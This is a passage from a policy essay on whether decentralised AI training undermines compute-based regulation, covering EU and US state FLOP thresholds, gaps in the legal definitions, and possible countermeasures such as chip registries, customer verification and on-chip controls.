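Decentralised training makes detection much harder. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that training BLOOM, the 176-billion-weight model that Petals later ran, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. This is an average of 150 kilowatts, enough to stand out on one building's electricity meter. If each drew 500 watts, the 100 or so machines that trained Pluralis-8B would have used a third as much in total, but only 12 kilowatt-hours a day each.

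However, networks that recruit strangers have to advertise. A public blockchain listed Covenant-72B's participants, and Pluralis ran a public dashboard, so officials could have followed both training runs online.

Governments can restrict some chips more easily than others. They can't realistically take back the gaming cards that people already own, but export controls can keep data-centre chips out of particular countries. The peers that trained Covenant-72B needed such chips, in servers with eight B200s. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant, and suggest extending them to the links inside each server and to the speed of a chip's memory. A copy of a model spread over several chips still needs fast links among them. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo reduce the traffic between copies, so slowing only the connections between servers would hinder training less than it once did.

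Measuring the computation is a smaller problem. Covenant AI could only estimate how much text its peers processed, and the rules don't clearly say whether rejected work counts. The network used 16.9 of the 24.4 contributions it received in an average round, so counting them all would raise the total from 4.8 × 10²³ to about 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The model falls in the same legal category either way. Governments also depend on developers to report their own figures, which is a more serious weakness. Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check them. A network without an organiser might have nobody to report a figure.

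Participants in decentralised networks still use chips from the same few manufacturers as everyone else. Barnett thinks governments could track new chips much more easily than those already sold.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has two levels. Under the first, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The 10²³ figure is a guideline that doesn't bind the courts. An earlier draft set it at 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

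The second level, 10²⁵ FLOP, is in the Act itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model above this level has "high impact capabilities". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider must also test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can place a model below this level in the same category if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

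Three American states set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Every developer above the threshold must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, is above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

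New York rewrote its RAISE Act in 2026 to align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July with an act that has closely matching definitions and thresholds, according to the same firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

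The table compares four training runs with these thresholds. A figure above 1 means that the run exceeds the threshold.

| Model | Computation (FLOP) | EU general-purpose guideline (10²³) | EU upper threshold (10²⁵) | State laws (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10²² | 0.31 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 4.8 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
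| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5,000 | 50 | 5 |

Pluralis-8B is below every threshold, although it would have exceeded the EU's draft guideline of 10²² FLOP. The Commission could still treat it as a general-purpose model if it proved capable enough across a wide range of tasks.

Covenant-72B exceeds only the EU's lower guideline. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* reported in July 2025 that Epoch AI had already identified at least 201 models trained with enough computation to meet it. Because Covenant AI published the weights under a free licence, it would probably be exempt from the documentation duties, but it would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training text. The law would treat the model much like any other open-weight model of its size, which seems reasonable given how far it trails the best ones.

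A decentralised run would need 21 times as much computing power as Covenant-72B to reach the EU's upper threshold and 208 times as much to reach the states' threshold. If the largest decentralised runs grew 20-fold a year, as they did on average from 2020 to 2025, they would reach the EU's threshold about one year after March 2026 and the states' after about 1.8 years. If they grew fivefold a year, the rate since INTELLECT-1, they would reach the EU's threshold after 1.9 years and the states' after 3.3.

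### Where the legal definitions fit badly

If a network passed 10²⁶ FLOP, its organiser would face only the lighter duties unless it also had $500 million in revenue. Kryś and colleagues put the combined funding of the most prominent start-ups in mid-2025 at less than a third of that. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but they acknowledged in the act that these companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk, which might require further laws. The state's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions every year, according to the National Law Review.

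All these rules are written for models with an identifiable developer. The amended RAISE Act comes closest to covering a network without one. The New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, the companion to the bill that the governor signed, defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same wording in a version from before the governor signed it. A court might so treat a network's participants as one developer. But New York also requires large developers to register their addresses, main owners and three contact people, which would be difficult for a network with no organisation behind it.

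Another gap is that, under the Commission's guidelines, people who improve someone else's model normally become its provider only if they use more than a third of the computation used for the original training. For Kimi K2.5 that would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the computation used to train Covenant-72B. Participants in a network of today's size could therefore train Kimi K2.5 much further without taking on a provider's duties. The Commission set the limit this high to spare small developers, most of whom make only minor changes.

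The thresholds also apply to one model at a time. If a "patchwork" AGI consisted of a hundred specialists the size of Pluralis-8B, each would fall below every threshold, and even their combined computation would be less than a third of the EU's upper threshold. Heim and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2 as a real specialist that a threshold would miss. It predicts protein shapes better than people can, but took less than 10²³ operations to train.

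The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable only on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A team that small will presumably concentrate on the largest companies.

### How long thresholds can last

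The policy writer Dean Ball doubted from the start that computing thresholds would last, and Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (around autumn 2024) gives his reasons. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small developers, and governments have to raise it to spare them. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less computation, so capable models fall below the raised threshold. Ball's example was GPT-4, which much smaller models matched on key tests within 18 months. He added that a threshold for customers of a single data centre is of little use if one training run can use many data centres.

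The state laws passed since then only partly address this objection. Their revenue test protects small developers without raising the threshold, but it also exempts small companies from most duties, however capable their models are.

Kryś and colleagues share some of Ball's doubts. They warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a training run so that no part attracts a regulator's attention. They think methods that need little communication make this much more feasible, but they don't know how likely anyone is to try it.

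Heim and Pilz consider such fears overstated, but they were talking about frontier models, which need too many chips for anyone to hide a training run by scattering it. Kryś and colleagues also worry about less advanced models, which need far fewer chips. Both views can be right. How much the concern about less advanced models matters depends on whether a model some way behind the frontier can still do serious harm. GLM-5.3's attacks on the Firefox browser suggest that it can, although that model came from a company with its own data centre.

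For now, better algorithms threaten the thresholds more than decentralised training does. If algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, then in a little over two years a training run the size of Covenant-72B will match what 10²⁶ FLOP achieves today, even if decentralised networks don't grow. A small company with one ordinary cluster would benefit just as much. Thresholds can still identify the few developers with the most computing power, but they are much less useful for identifying everyone who can reach a particular level of ability.

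Barnett, who works at MIRI, is the most pessimistic. He lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of halting the development of more dangerous AI. He judges a few to be reversible, such as tampering with the devices that monitor chips, but thinks advances in distributed training would be difficult to reverse and gains in efficiency almost impossible. These ratings are his own judgements, and he admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. His rating for efficiency is hard to dispute, since researchers would still know the methods already published.

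Barnett also argues that governments can restrain training much more easily than inference. A frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. GLM-5.3 ran on eight desktop computers, which supports his point about inference. Deleting a dangerous model wouldn't be enough, because its developer couldn't prove to other countries that no copies remained. He therefore wants governments to be able to stop such models before anyone trains them.

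### What governments could do about it

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines how feasible it would be to evade oversight by spreading out hardware. It recommends countermeasures including whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting and limits on the memory and computing power of clusters. These and other proposals differ widely in cost and in how much they would intrude on innocent people.

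Cloud companies could be required to verify who rents large amounts of computing power, as banks verify their customers. Heim and colleagues think this would place almost no burden on consumers if it applied only to very large customers. Cloud companies could count the chip-hours each customer uses without looking at the customer's data. The main weakness is that each company sees only its own customers, so the companies would have to share information, which increases the risk of leaks. Checks on large customers would also have missed Covenant-72B's peers, since each needed only one server.

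The United States had begun to build such a system. A 2023 executive order required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Later that year, Kryś and colleagues judged that work on customer checks was moving too slowly.

**Monitoring what chips are doing.** To bill customers, cloud companies already record power use, network traffic and the number of chips in use. Ansari reports that software using this data recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when users weren't trying to mislead it, and accuracy falls when several providers share a training run. False alarms would also be common. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs and the software was right 95% of the time for both kinds, it would find 95 of them and wrongly flag 495 other jobs, so someone would have to look more closely at the work of hundreds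 of innocent customers.

**Chip registries.** A register of data-centre chips would be fairly easy to start, because five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Registering the rest, about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, would be harder. If the register missed one in 200 of these, about 29,000 would be unaccounted for. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes only about 20,000 H100s for 100 days, so the missing chips would be enough for one if somebody brought them together. Smuggled chips have no reliable paperwork, and Barnett expects governments to resist listing chips at military sites.

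Barnett also suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encouraging them to rent from cloud companies instead. This would make chips much easier to track, but it would also make universities and small companies more dependent on hyperscale data centres. People who support decentralised AI to reduce that dependence would lose most of what they want.

Under Barnett's plan, any cluster above a certain size would have to move into a monitored data centre. If smaller, scattered clusters could still train dangerous models together, governments might lower that size or limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster could have. The burden grows quickly as the limit falls. The eight desktop machines that ran GLM-5.3 had 1,024 gigabytes of memory between them, which a small office might own for ordinary reasons. Covering every participant in the Pluralis-8B run would require a limit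 of 24 gigabytes, which would mean regulating home gaming computers.

Heim and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from these rules to protect privacy and prevent abuse of power. Decentralised training makes that exemption difficult to maintain because it combines small computers into a large one. The less computation a dangerous model needs, the harder it is to exempt ordinary users without also exempting the people the rules are meant to catch.

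**Whistleblowers.** Protecting employees who report dangers costs little and doesn't require anyone to monitor the public. California forbids frontier developers from punishing staff who report a catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. These protections suit companies better than networks. The Illinois text, for instance, covers employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents, which wouldn't include someone who lent a graphics card to a network. But an open network has many potential witnesses, and a law could protect them too.

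Inspectors could visit large data centres or work there permanently, as they do at American nuclear power stations. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust. Inspecting a few dozen large sites would be manageable, but inspecting thousands of small ones would take far more staff. Entering people's homes to inspect computers would normally require evidence against a particular person.

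**Controls built into chips.** A chip could report its location, count its own operations or stop working without a valid licence. In one design that Ansari describes, 10,000 small security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each would take up only about 0.5% of an H100, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that the controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. Chips already sold would not have these controls. Someone would also have to add up the counts from all the chips working on one model. Whoever issued the licences could switch off other people's computers, so this measure might concentrate power more than any of the others.

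**Restrictions on research.** Barnett's plan would also restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or improves distributed training. This would presumably include Google's work on DiLoCo, even though that work also helps companies cope with broken chips. Governments might enforce the rule by tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Barnett warns that enforcement may be difficult, although the relatively small number of people who can advance the frontier might help. The rule would also severely limit scientific freedom, and much of the research on training over slow links is already public.

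Customer checks, protection for whistleblowers and a register of data-centre chips seem worth having whether or not decentralised training succeeds, because they also help with oversight of the largest companies. The more intrusive measures are hard to justify while the best decentralised models are much weaker than open-weight models from data centres. Barnett would reply that some of these measures take years to prepare, so a government that waits for clear danger may act too late.

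### When more of the computing goes into running models

Training thresholds work best when a model's ability depends mainly on how much computation went into training it. Reasoning models weaken this link because they perform better when they have more time to work on a problem. If reasoning is equivalent to about a tenfold increase in initial training, as one estimate suggests, a reasoning model trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like a model without reasoning trained with nearly 10²⁶. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that rapid growth in the computing used to run models could undermine rules based on training.

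Oversight based on computing power also depends on what counts as training. In the INTELLECT-2 run, writing answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, so a regulator who counted only the second part would record less than a fifth of the total. The state laws include the computing used for reinforcement learning, which seems to cover both parts. The definition matters particularly for decentralised networks, because scattered machines are best suited to writing answers. According to Transformer's article, if reinforcement learning becomes a bigger part of training, large companies may also have less need for the huge sites and fibre links that make their work easy to see.

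The same shift could make other things easier to oversee. A model that is dangerous only when run for a very long time or in very many copies probably still needs a data centre. GovAI adds that open-weight models would matter somewhat less, because the weights are of limited use to people who can't afford to run them well. The first human-level systems would also have less impact if each copy were expensive to run. Regulators would then need to focus more on who runs models on a large scale and less on who trained them.

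Watching inference is more intrusive than watching training, however, because the computers that answer questions handle the private messages of millions of people, while a training run uses a company's own data. Barnett suggests checking only that chips run approved models, which might avoid reading those messages, but the technology is still at an early stage.

Barnett accepts that compute governance would probably become infeasible if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. Byrnes expects human-level AI to need roughly that hardware.
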